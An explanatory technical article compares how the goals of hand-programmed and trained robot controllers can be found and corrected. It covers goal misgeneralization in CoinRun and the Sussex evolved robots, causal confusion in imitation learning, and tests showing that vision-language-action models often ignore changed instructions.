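# Editing and correcting the goals of learned robot controllers, compared with hand-programmed ones

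## Where programmed and trained controllers keep their goals

A robot controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into actions. In a factory arm, it may be a few hundred lines of code written by an engineer. In much current research, it is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values set by training. Machine-learning researchers call such a controller a policy. Both kinds of controller normally run in a closed loop, in which each action changes the scene and therefore what the sensors register next.

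A controller's goal is the outcome its behaviour reliably brings about across situations, whether or not anyone has written it down. Correcting a goal means changing that outcome while keeping the robot's skills. How hard this is depends largely on where the controller stores its goal. A hand-programmed controller usually stores it where a person can find and edit it, but a trained one usually does not.

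### A cup on the stove

In an invented example, a kitchen arm picks up used cups and puts them on the stove, but its owner wants them in the sink. The arm also grips cups well, rarely spills, and stacks plates on the rack, and the owner wants all of that to stay the same. Engineers call a correction local if it changes only the behaviour it is meant to change.

Suppose the controller is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and has written rules for moving between them. The arm starts in FIND_CUP, moves to GRASP when the camera detects a cup, then to CARRY, and to RELEASE once the gripper is over the target. The target is set by a line near the top of the file, such as `cup_target = STOVE`, and a programmer can change it by replacing STOVE with SINK. The GRASP state never reads that line, so the grip stays the same, and a text search for `cup_target` finds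 every part of the program that does read it. This edit may not be enough, because the bottom of a sink is lower than a stove top. If somebody tuned the release height for the stove, the arm will now drop cups from too high until that value, which is also in the file, is changed.

A planner has no fixed sequence of steps. It considers many possible motions, predicts where each would leave the cup, scores every prediction with a written cost function and carries out the cheapest. A very simple cost would be

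J = d² + λp

where d is the distance in metres from the cup's final position to the target, p is the length of the path and λ sets how heavily path length counts. The target's coordinates are inside d. Once the owner has exchanged the stove's coordinates for the sink's, the planner works out the new route by itself.

Even so, the outcome can differ from the target in the code. If the cup starts a distance L from the sink and the arm moves it in a straight line but stops x metres short, the cost is x² + λ(L − x), which is smallest at x = λ/2. With λ at 0.2 the arm lets go of every cup ten centimetres short of the sink. The written target is the sink and the actual result is a cup on the counter. This is an easy fault to mend, because one line of algebra contains the whole cause: λ is too large. (Some planners use a cost or reward that a network has learned, and then the entry is harder to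 read.)

Suppose the controller is instead a network trained on several hundred recordings of a person putting cups on the stove. It consists of millions or billions of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. No weight is labeled "stove", so a text search finds nothing. The stove is represented only in how all the weights together turn an image of a cup into motor commands that end with the arm above the stove. Someone who changes a weight at random cannot tell beforehand whether the arm will put cups elsewhere, drop them, or behave as before. The owner has to work indirectly, by retraining the network on better examples, interfering with its computation while it runs, searching for the weights responsible, or putting a second program between the network and the motors.

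### Controllers that people write

The simplest hand-written controller is a feedback rule. For one joint of the arm it might be u = K(q* − q), where q is the measured angle, q* the desired angle, u the command to the motor and K a number that sets how hard the motor pushes. The goal is q*, and a programmer can change it by typing another number.

Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. The planner is the obvious place for the goal in such a design, since it cannot start without one.

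Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the work differently in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), building controllers from complete behaviours stacked in layers. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about without hitting anything, and level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned higher levels, up to reasoning about how objects behave. Once programmers have finished and debugged level 0, they never alter it. The next layer can read level 0's internal data and substitute its own signals, while level 0 keeps running. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

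No single line in such a program specifies the robot's goal. Several layers can work towards different goals at once, and the wiring between them determines which layer's output reaches the motors. Each module is still readable, though, because it is a small state machine with named states. The Avoid module combines a repulsive force computed from sonar readings with the desired heading, then tests whether the result is significant against a value written in the code as 1.0. A programmer who wants to change how the robot avoids furniture can start with this module.

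A programmer who followed Brooks would correct the cup arm by leaving the stove layer alone and adding a sink layer that overrides it. Brooks considers it an advantage that lower layers still act sensibly when a higher layer cannot produce results in time. But when the higher layer is there to correct a goal, this fallback is a drawback, because the arm would go back to putting cups on the stove whenever the sink layer stalled.

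### Controllers that come out of training

To make a trained controller, people write a training procedure and supply examples or a score. The procedure then sets the controller's weights, so nobody writes them directly.

In imitation learning the examples are demonstrations, usually recordings of a robot doing the task under a person's control. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training objective for large robot networks, which in slightly simplified notation is

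maximise over θ: E[ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ]

Here o is the observation (camera images and the positions of the robot's joints), ℓ is the written instruction, a is the short run of actions that followed in the demonstration, θ is the full set of weights, and E is an average over the recorded data. Training adjusts θ until the network gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for where the cup ends up. If every demonstration finishes at the stove, the network learns that destination through a great many small associations between images and arm movements.

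In reinforcement learning, the robot, or often a simulation of it, tries out actions, and a program awards a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. A programmer might set the reward to 1 when a cup rests on the stove and 0 otherwise. The line of code that mentions the stove is part of the training program, so deleting it after training doesn't affect the arm, and changing "stove" to "sink" has no effect until somebody runs the training again.

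Artificial evolution also needs a score, and uses it to breed controllers. A well-documented example comes from the University of Sussex, where Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, evolved networks for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had touch sensors and two light sensors, and it moved in a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Each population began as 60 random genotypes, strings that encoded both a network and the placing of the light sensors. In every generation the program tested each robot eight times from different starting positions and kept the worst result as its fitness. It then bred the next generation with mutation and crossover, for 100 generations in all. The score for one test was

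E = Σ_t exp(−s|r(t)|²)

where r(t) is the vector from the robot to the centre of the arena at time t and s is a scale factor. A robot earned more the longer it stayed at or near the centre.

The best controller, C1, drove to the centre and spun on the spot. Although it had only fifteen units, the researchers could not tell from the wiring diagram how it worked. They first removed redundant units, such as one with no outgoing connections, many of them probably left over from earlier generations. Next they recorded the activity of every unit during a run and removed those that took no part in steering by light. Random noise inside the network still made its workings hard to see, so they switched the noise off, which they point out a biologist cannot do in a real nervous system. Finally, they redrew the diagram without its original division into input, hidden and output units, because evolution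 had turned some of the touch-sensor inputs into relays between other units.

According to the resulting explanation, unit 2, one of those former touch inputs, is mostly active while the light sensors receive a lot of light. It blocks unit 12, and the robot travels. At the centre, the sensors take in more of the dark wall and the light reading drops, so unit 2 switches off, unit 12 switches on and the robot spins. The robot stops travelling where the light falls to a certain level, which in that arena happened to be the middle. Cliff and colleagues note that the behaviour depends on the ratio of wall height to floor diameter. On this account, C1 contains nothing like the coordinates of the centre, so an engineer who wanted the robot to wait somewhere else would have no stored position to change.

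The Sussex researchers had to start the analysis again for C2, the best controller from a separate population evolved under the same score. C2 behaved almost identically to C1, but its light sensors pointed 60 degrees to either side instead of 6 as in C1, it used only the right-hand sensor, and it drove backwards. An edit worked out on C1 would have been useless on C2. Still, the work is evidence that a goal nobody wrote down can be studied, since the researchers did find out how the controllers worked, in networks of about fifteen units and with full access to a simulation.

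### Raising a robot

Developmental robotics leaves even the task out of the program. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, *Science*, 2001) contrasts this with "manual development", in which an engineer starts with a task, designs a representation for it, writes the program and runs it. A developmental roboticist designs a body and a general learning program, then switches the robot on, which the paper calls its "birth". People then "raise" the robot by interacting with it. The programmer does not know what tasks later owners will teach.

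Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, write a conventional robot as A = H(E, T), where a human designer H produces the agent A from its working conditions E and its task T. They write a developmental robot at birth as A(0) = H(E). This formula omits T, so any goal the robot later has must come from experience. Their group's robot SAIL learned to navigate corridors after a person pushed it along them, and a human sitter encouraged or discouraged its behaviour with "good" and "bad" buttons.

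The *Science* article describes teaching through interaction and does not discuss opening the robot up, but two companion texts are more definite. *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (2000), a white paper by the same seven authors, describes humans interacting with such robots only through the robots' sensors and effectors. In the other, Weng and Zhang state that after birth the internal representation "is not accessible to the human teacher". This reads more as a rule of method than a physical barrier, since the white paper also describes a future in which people copy a robot's developed software onto millions of other computers. Anyone with the file could open it, but no programmer chose what its entries stand for.

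The owner of a developmental arm would therefore correct it by teaching. She could press "bad" when a cup touches the stove, or take hold of the arm and guide it to the sink, which Weng and Zhang list as another way to teach. She would learn whether the correction had worked by watching what the arm does with the next few cups.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

Much recent research on correcting trained controllers concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA, so outside researchers can examine its weights. The company Physical Intelligence built another, π0.5, and Black and colleagues used it to run mobile robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a family of simulated table-top manipulation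 tasks, and count how many rollouts (complete runs of the controller on a task) succeed.

A VLA first converts its inputs into tokens, small units that the network represents as vectors, or lists of numbers. In π0.5, a vision encoder turns each patch of a camera image into a vector, and a lookup table does the same for each piece of the instruction. For the cup arm, the instruction "put the cup in the sink" becomes a handful of vectors, and the camera images become many more.

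These vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers with the same general design and different weights. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, so that the vectors for an image patch showing a cup and for the word "cup" can affect one another. Further arithmetic follows, and the layer adds its result to the vector that came in:

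h_new = h + F(h, the other tokens' vectors; W)

W stands for the layer's weights. The vectors h and the intermediate results inside F are activations, the values that the network computes for one input. Moving the cup two centimetres to the left changes the activations but not the weights. Editing a weight can change the robot's response to every future input, whereas altering an activation affects the run in progress.

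One way for the network to produce movement is to predict actions one after another as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model predicts words. π0.5 uses this method in the first phase of its training. To control the robot, it uses an "action expert", a separate, smaller set of weights that handles the action tokens. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth sequence of motor commands, a technique called flow matching. The robot carries out this sequence, called a chunk, then the cameras deliver new images and the cycle repeats.

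π0.5 also has a readable intermediate stage. Before it computes any movement it generates a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". Black and colleagues write the whole as

π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) · π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the overall instruction and ℓ′ the subtask text. The actions depend on ℓ′ and on the observation, and no longer directly on ℓ. A person watching the cup arm could read "put the cup on the stove" a moment before it happened. That is more than most networks offer, though still less than the line `cup_target = STOVE`, because the weights decide both which subtask text appears and what the arm does in response to it.

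It is also hard to tell which training data gave such a model a particular habit. π0.5, for example, started with the weights of a vision-language model trained on web data. Its developers then trained it on a mixture of data, and 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. These included other kinds of robots, laboratory recordings and captioned pictures. The developers then specialised the model for mobile manipulation by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

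### Reward, instruction and goal

People in robotics often use the word "goal" for three different things. A reward is a number that scores behaviour during training or planning. An instruction is an input that somebody types or speaks while the robot is running. The goal itself is what the robot's behaviour reliably brings about, and neither the reward nor the instruction determines it.

The instruction given to a trained robot arm can differ from the arm's goal. The owner of an arm trained to move cups might type "put the cup in the sink" and see it go to the stove, even though nothing has malfunctioned. If every demonstration with a cup in view ended at the stove, the network could predict the demonstrator's movements from the images alone, and training did not penalize it for ignoring the words. If the demonstrations had paired many different instructions with many different destinations,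 the owner might have been able to correct the goal just by typing a new sentence.

A reward can differ from the goal in a similar way, and the Sussex group found this with a physical robot. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, hung a small robot with a camera from an overhead gantry and evolved controllers to approach a strip of white paper on a dark wall. They sampled the robot's position twenty times in each run, gave higher scores for being closer to the paper, and took each controller's worst result from four runs as its fitness. One controller turned until something bright fell within a particular patch of its visual field and then drove straight ahead. It could also follow a moving white cylinder, although it had not been evolved for that task. Others relied on different bright features of the room. When the researchers started these from new positions or made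 the target move, they tended to chase reflected spots of light along the walls. They could still steer by vision but steered towards the wrong thing, a failure researchers now call goal misgeneralization.

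## Why a trained goal cannot be edited like a line of code

The Sussex robots that chased spots of light had evolved in a room where several rules would take them to the white paper, and the rule the researchers wanted scored no higher than the others. Training data for most controllers likewise fit several goals equally well. Editing the goal by hand is also difficult because training usually spreads it over many weights, those weights serve other skills too, and in closed-loop operation a small change to one weight can greatly change where the robot ends up.

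### A controller with two weights

Suppose a robot on a straight track has to fetch a coin. It computes its heading, the point it drives towards, as

heading = w1 × (coin position) + w2 × (wall position)

In every training run the coin lies against the wall, so both have the same position, x. The robot's heading is therefore (w1 + w2)x, where w1 is the weight on the coin's position and w2 is the weight on the wall's. The robot reaches the coin whenever the two weights add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 make it seek only the coin, 0 and 1 make it seek only the wall, and 0.3 and 0.7 make it respond to both. All three pairs work equally well in training, and more runs of the same kind would not change that.

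Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here the size of each shift depends on the error and on that weight's input. The two inputs are always equal, so if both weights start at zero, they move together and both stop at 0.5. With a hundred equal inputs, each weight would stop at 0.01.

Now somebody moves the coin to 0 and leaves the wall at 10. The robot heads for 5, where there is nothing. To delete the wall goal, an engineer sets w2 to zero. In this test the robot then heads for 0, where the coin is, so the repair looks complete. But in the original task, with coin and wall both at 10, the robot now heads for 5 and stops halfway, because w2 had contributed half of the heading.

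The right edit changes both weights, setting w1 to 1 and w2 to 0. The original data fit these weights no better than 0.5 and 0.5, because they only require the two to sum to 1. A new run with the coin at 0 and the wall at 10 requires w2 to be 0, so the engineer needs both the old and new runs to get the right weights. Retraining on the new run alone leaves w1 unchanged, because the coin's position is 0, and produces the same broken controller as the crude edit. This is a very small case of the loss of old skills in fine-tuning.

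*CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem in a robot that a person is teaching to make coffee. If the cup always stands next to a bowl during teaching, the robot may learn to locate the cup by the bowl's position, and it will still grasp the cup in every training example.

### CoinRun

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a controller keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. It can happen even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the field's first explicit examples. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores.

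The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it by accident, so a plain success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment, tested on 50,000 levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, and a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. Two of the paper's authors work for Aligned AI, and the paper promotes that company's proprietary remedy, so they had some interest in the standard agent doing poorly. Still, the team observed the same behaviour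 as Langosco's group, including an agent that jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

It was hard even to identify the wrong goal the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. Training also produced a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. An engineer relying on the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

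Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a controller's recorded run is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule from observations to actions. A controller has misgeneralized its goal if it scores low on the intended reward but the pursuit of some reward still explains its run better. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy aimed at the wrong goal was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that was simply incompetent. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

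Better training data largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level were enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The experiment is now a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the term.

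### How much separating data is enough

The two per cent figure is not a general rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for the extreme case, in which two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation. It shows that if training can return any capable agent that does well in those situations, it can return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The lemma does not estimate how likely this is.

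*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the more usual case, where a few training levels do separate the goals. For example, a mouse might be trained in mazes where the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops within 0.01 of that average may therefore produce the corner-seeking mouse, and the paper proves a general version of this.

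Its proposed alternative uses regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible result on a level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is expected reward. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. In practice one program trains the policy while another, the adversary, keeps feeding it levels on which its regret appears high. A corner-seeking mouse would get more and more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best achievable reward on any mix of the available levels, provided the policy can observe the whole level.

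They tested this in three grid-world tasks. In two of them, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1 per cent did. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method they tested worked at 1 per cent. However, the adversary needs the best possible score on a level. In a task with keys and chests, one of the methods estimated it from the best score so far and did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires somebody to produce the separating situations and score them correctly. For the cup arm, that would mean setting up scenes in which the stove is not the right destination.

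### Goals left over from earlier training

Many controllers go through several rounds of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what remains of the earlier training. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent to reach a different object. This gave 108 agents, and adding versions with distracting objects brought the total to 298. They tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue.

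The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. After the second round of training, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals had a feature in common, the preference for that feature grew stronger and hindered the learning of new ones.

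Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed level. If that level is 1, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives red 0.5 and cross 0.5. When the agent is then retrained on a red ring, red already supplies 0.5, so red and ring split the missing 0.5 equally, and red rises to 0.75 and ring to 0.25. The red ring is now worth 1, but the old red cross is worth 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. An agent that has fully learned its new task would therefore still lean towards the old target whenever both are in view.

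The fitted model is more complicated, because agents learn some features faster than others. A version that ignored the order of training predicted nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the behaviour. Brown and Young used one network design and one training run per agent. Their agents usually followed shape more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting which feature a robot arm will learn to follow.

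### Causal confusion

Imitation learning has a similar problem, called causal confusion, in which a network treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict braking from the light. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

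To produce this confusion on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the network's input in several simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with the added input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse. They also reprint results from a driving simulator, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted better than one without them but averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38. A confused controller may just crash, which hardly counts as having a wrong goal. But when the misleading cue marks a place, as the bowl beside the cup does, the robot can go competently to the wrong place.

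Their remedy was to train a single network with randomly chosen inputs masked and an extra signal showing which ones were missing, so that it learned a separate rule for every subset of inputs. They then ran the different versions and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In two of the tasks, this took tens of runs and identified the true causes. Deleting an input from such a network is safe because the network has learned to act on the remaining inputs alone, whereas the two-weight robot was never trained to act using only w1.

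The method needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each number mixed several quantities, results got worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that they tested it in simplified environments with the misleading cue added by hand. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to steer a network towards the right parts of an image.

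### Many weights with several jobs

The two-weight robot at least has one weight labelled "coin" and another labelled "wall", but in a large network the coin's influence passes through many unlabelled weights. Two networks that behave identically can also respond very differently to an edit.

Some evidence comes from Picbreeder, a system in which people selectively bred pictures drawn by small neural networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared these networks with others trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), units in the bred networks often stood for coherent features, while the trained networks were disorganised, and changing one of their weights altered the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain,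 and it involved no robot. Evolution also doesn't guarantee a tidy network, as the Sussex group's long struggle with fifteen units shows.

Weights also have more than one use. In the cup arm, weights that respond to the edge of the stove might help both to choose the destination and to keep the gripper from hitting the metal. Silencing them could stop deliveries to the stove but also cause a collision on the way to the sink. Brown and Young saw signs of this in their mazes, where training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another that had played no part in the task.

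### Small changes in a closed loop

A robot's error changes what it senses next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. If each step multiplies a robot's deviation by 1.05, one millimetre grows to 13 centimetres after a hundred steps. With a factor of 0.95, it shrinks to less than 0.01 millimetres.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, measured how small changes to a network's weights affect the behavior of simulated robots, including a two-legged walker. They trained networks to imitate an expert under easy conditions, with plentiful data and no randomness in the physics. Then they changed the weights of a controller that walked well in small steps and ran each version twenty times. The error in predicting the expert's next action changed smoothly, but the reward for the whole walk varied erratically. Averaging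 the weights over the course of training removed most of the instability.

Those shifts came from training, not from an attempt to edit a goal. But a deliberate edit also shifts the weights, and an engineer who checked it only against recorded actions could miss the damage. Such damage is probably more serious in a walking robot, which falls over when it stumbles, than in an arm setting down a cup.

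Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned controller. This is a worst-case result. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the exponential growth, and the theorem for stable systems does not cover controllers that carry out chunks of actions, as π0.5 does.

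### Tangled programs and trained controllers with readable goals

Hand-written controllers can be hard to correct too. Take a joint with inertia m under the rule

u = K(q* − q) − Dv

where q* − q is the distance still to go, v is the joint's speed and D is a second gain that damps the motion. Whether the joint overshoots depends on D / (2√(mK)), which should be at least 1. An engineer who starts at exactly 1 and makes K four times larger, to get a quicker arm, halves this ratio, and the arm now overshoots its target by about 16 per cent. As with the two-weight robot, the right edit changes both numbers, and D has to double. The difference is that the engineer can work this out on paper before the arm moves.

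Layering and size can also make a hand-programmed controller hard to edit. In a controller built the way Brooks proposed, a new target in one layer has no effect while another layer overrides it. In a large code base, one module may read `cup_target` while another, written years earlier, sends anything shaped like a cup to the nearest flat metal surface. A text search for `cup_target` will miss the second module, and the programmer may need days of tracing to find it. But somebody wrote the line responsible for a reason, and once the programmer finds it, they can usually change it without teaching the arm to grip again.

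A learned goal is sometimes readable after training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy trained as a decision tree, a readable set of if-then tests. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the tree's tests showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal itself. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved, which confirmed this. Reading the tree exposed the fault but did not supply the missing rule for finding a goal somewhere else.

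Other trained controllers take their goal as an input or generate it as an explicit target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets and plan towards them, with a separate estimator that can reject a bad target before the agent acts on it. A VLA's written instruction is also a goal input. But if the words and the scene always coincided in training, as the coin and the wall did, a new instruction may not change the robot's behaviour, and some VLAs do continue with the old task.

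## Finding out which goal a controller pursues

When the owner of the kitchen arm types "put the cup in the sink" and the arm puts it on the stove, any of four faults could be responsible. The arm may lack the skill of placing things in a sink. It may map the word "sink" to a different object. Its network may encode the instruction correctly but not use it. Or the arm may have the wrong objective, such as leaving the cup on the nearest flat surface. Each fault needs a different correction, so the owner should identify the fault before she changes anything.

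A programmer can usually find out which goal a hand-programmed arm pursues by reading its log, a file in which the program records its states and variables as it runs. If the skill is missing, the log contains `target = SINK`, then an error because the planner found no path over the tap, then a fallback to the stove. If the program misreads a word, the log contains a dictionary entry that translates "sink" as STOVE. If the program stores the instruction without using it, the log contains `requested = SINK` and, a few lines later, `cup_target = STOVE`, because nobody wrote the line that copies the first value into the second. If the objective is wrong, the log lists a lower cost for the stove than for the sink, perhaps because the cost function weighs path length too heavily. The programmer can pause the program at the suspicious line, change the value and see where the arm goes.

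Engineers can log a learned controller as they can a hand-programmed one, but a record of every activation is a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) write in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that engineers can inspect the models inside a traditional robot controller, but have no principled way to find why a vision-language-action model (VLA) fails except by observing its behaviour. Diagnosis therefore starts with behaviour. The engineer first changes the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, then moves the target or removes any cue the controller may be using in its place, and then examines the activations.

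### New words in an unchanged scene

A robot's normal success rate cannot show whether it follows instructions, because it may have worked out what to do from the scene alone. Changing only the instruction tests this, because a robot that follows instructions then has to do something different. For the test to be fair, the newly requested object must be in view, within reach and of a kind the robot has learned to handle.

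Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test on two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They used LIBERO-Object, the part of LIBERO in which the arm has to pick one grocery item out of six and put it in a basket. In each of ten scenes, they kept the objects and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the item named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. All the items appear in the training data. The team repeated the test with the two VLAs on real robots in six table-top scenes. A run counted as "heading for" an object if the robot made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

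| Setting | Controller | Headed for requested object | Completed requested task | Headed for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
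| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All four controllers mostly carried on with the original object. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain this for π0.5 in simulation, because when it did head for the requested object, it finished the task about 88 per cent of the time (11.5 out of 13.0), slightly more often than with the original object. On the real robot, it finished only about 54 per cent of such attempts, against 92 per cent for the original object, so weaker skill may have contributed.

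The team also tested π0.5 with every object name replaced by a random noun, and with the whole instruction replaced by a random sentence, built from templates that can produce "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully." They still counted success on the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed that task in 98.2 per cent of runs with normal instructions, 96.6 per cent with random nouns and 64.9 per cent with random sentences. On LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene, the corresponding figures were 98.0, 81.5 and 11.7 per cent. Words evidently matter more when the scene leaves the task open. But a fall in success shows only that the words have some effect, and the robot may still reach for the ketchup when somebody asks for milk.

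An empty instruction has the same limitation, and the results vary widely. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts of six controllers, five of them VLAs. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, still reached 96.0 per cent on LIBERO-Object. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured 56.6 per cent for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, much higher than Grant's group found. An earlier abstract by Grant and colleagues, based on about 25,000 rollouts of three models, had reported that empty instructions worked as well as correct ones. The larger study does not support this, so the test is worth running on the exact version of the controller that needs correcting.

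Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. This is alarming, but it is a poor way to tell the faults apart, because the network may have ignored the whole sentence or only mishandled the word "not". Naming a different object avoids that ambiguity.

### Moving the target and removing its rival

If the arm still goes to the stove, the next step is to change the scene. Fang and colleagues built a set of tests called LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. They recorded separately whether the gripper touched the requested object, which they call grounding, and whether the robot completed the task. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of runs and the object of the original training task in 65.6 per cent. (A run can count towards both.)

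They then removed the original object from the scene in one group of these tasks, leaving the new instructions unchanged. Averaged over three VLAs, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and task completion doubled from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. If the robots had lacked the skill or misread the word, removing a different object should have helped much less. Accidents probably don't explain the doubling in completed tasks, although removing an object does make accidental contact with the right one more likely.

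Results varied widely around these averages. With the rival object removed, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, touched the right object in 92.7 per cent of runs but completed the task in only 51.1 per cent. Most of its remaining failures came after it had reached the right object, which suggests that it lacked skill. Removing the rival raised OpenVLA-OFT's rate of contact with the right object from 6.8 to only 31.9 per cent, so the rival cannot have been its only problem.

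Fang's group also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm, giving it twenty demonstrations of one task in a scene and at most one of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and most of the training was on the middle one. The arm reached the correct cup in 20 per cent of trials when asked for the left cup and 30 per cent when asked for the right. In another scene, it succeeded in five of ten trials with a cube that was absent from fine-tuning. In four of the five failures, it went for the familiar object instead. Sorting failures by what the robot did takes little effort and is more informative than a success rate alone.

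Removing the rival shows whether it was interfering, but to find out what the controller pursues, an engineer has to separate the possible targets. The cup arm might be heading for the stove, for any metal surface, or for a fixed point on the worktop. She could move the stove to the other end and put a metal tray in its place. If the arm follows the stove, she can rule out the other two explanations. If it goes to the tray, she can replace the tray with a wooden board. If the arm still goes there, it is probably heading for that fixed point. In CoinRun, where the agent has no instruction to ignore, experiments like this were the main way to learn what it pursued.

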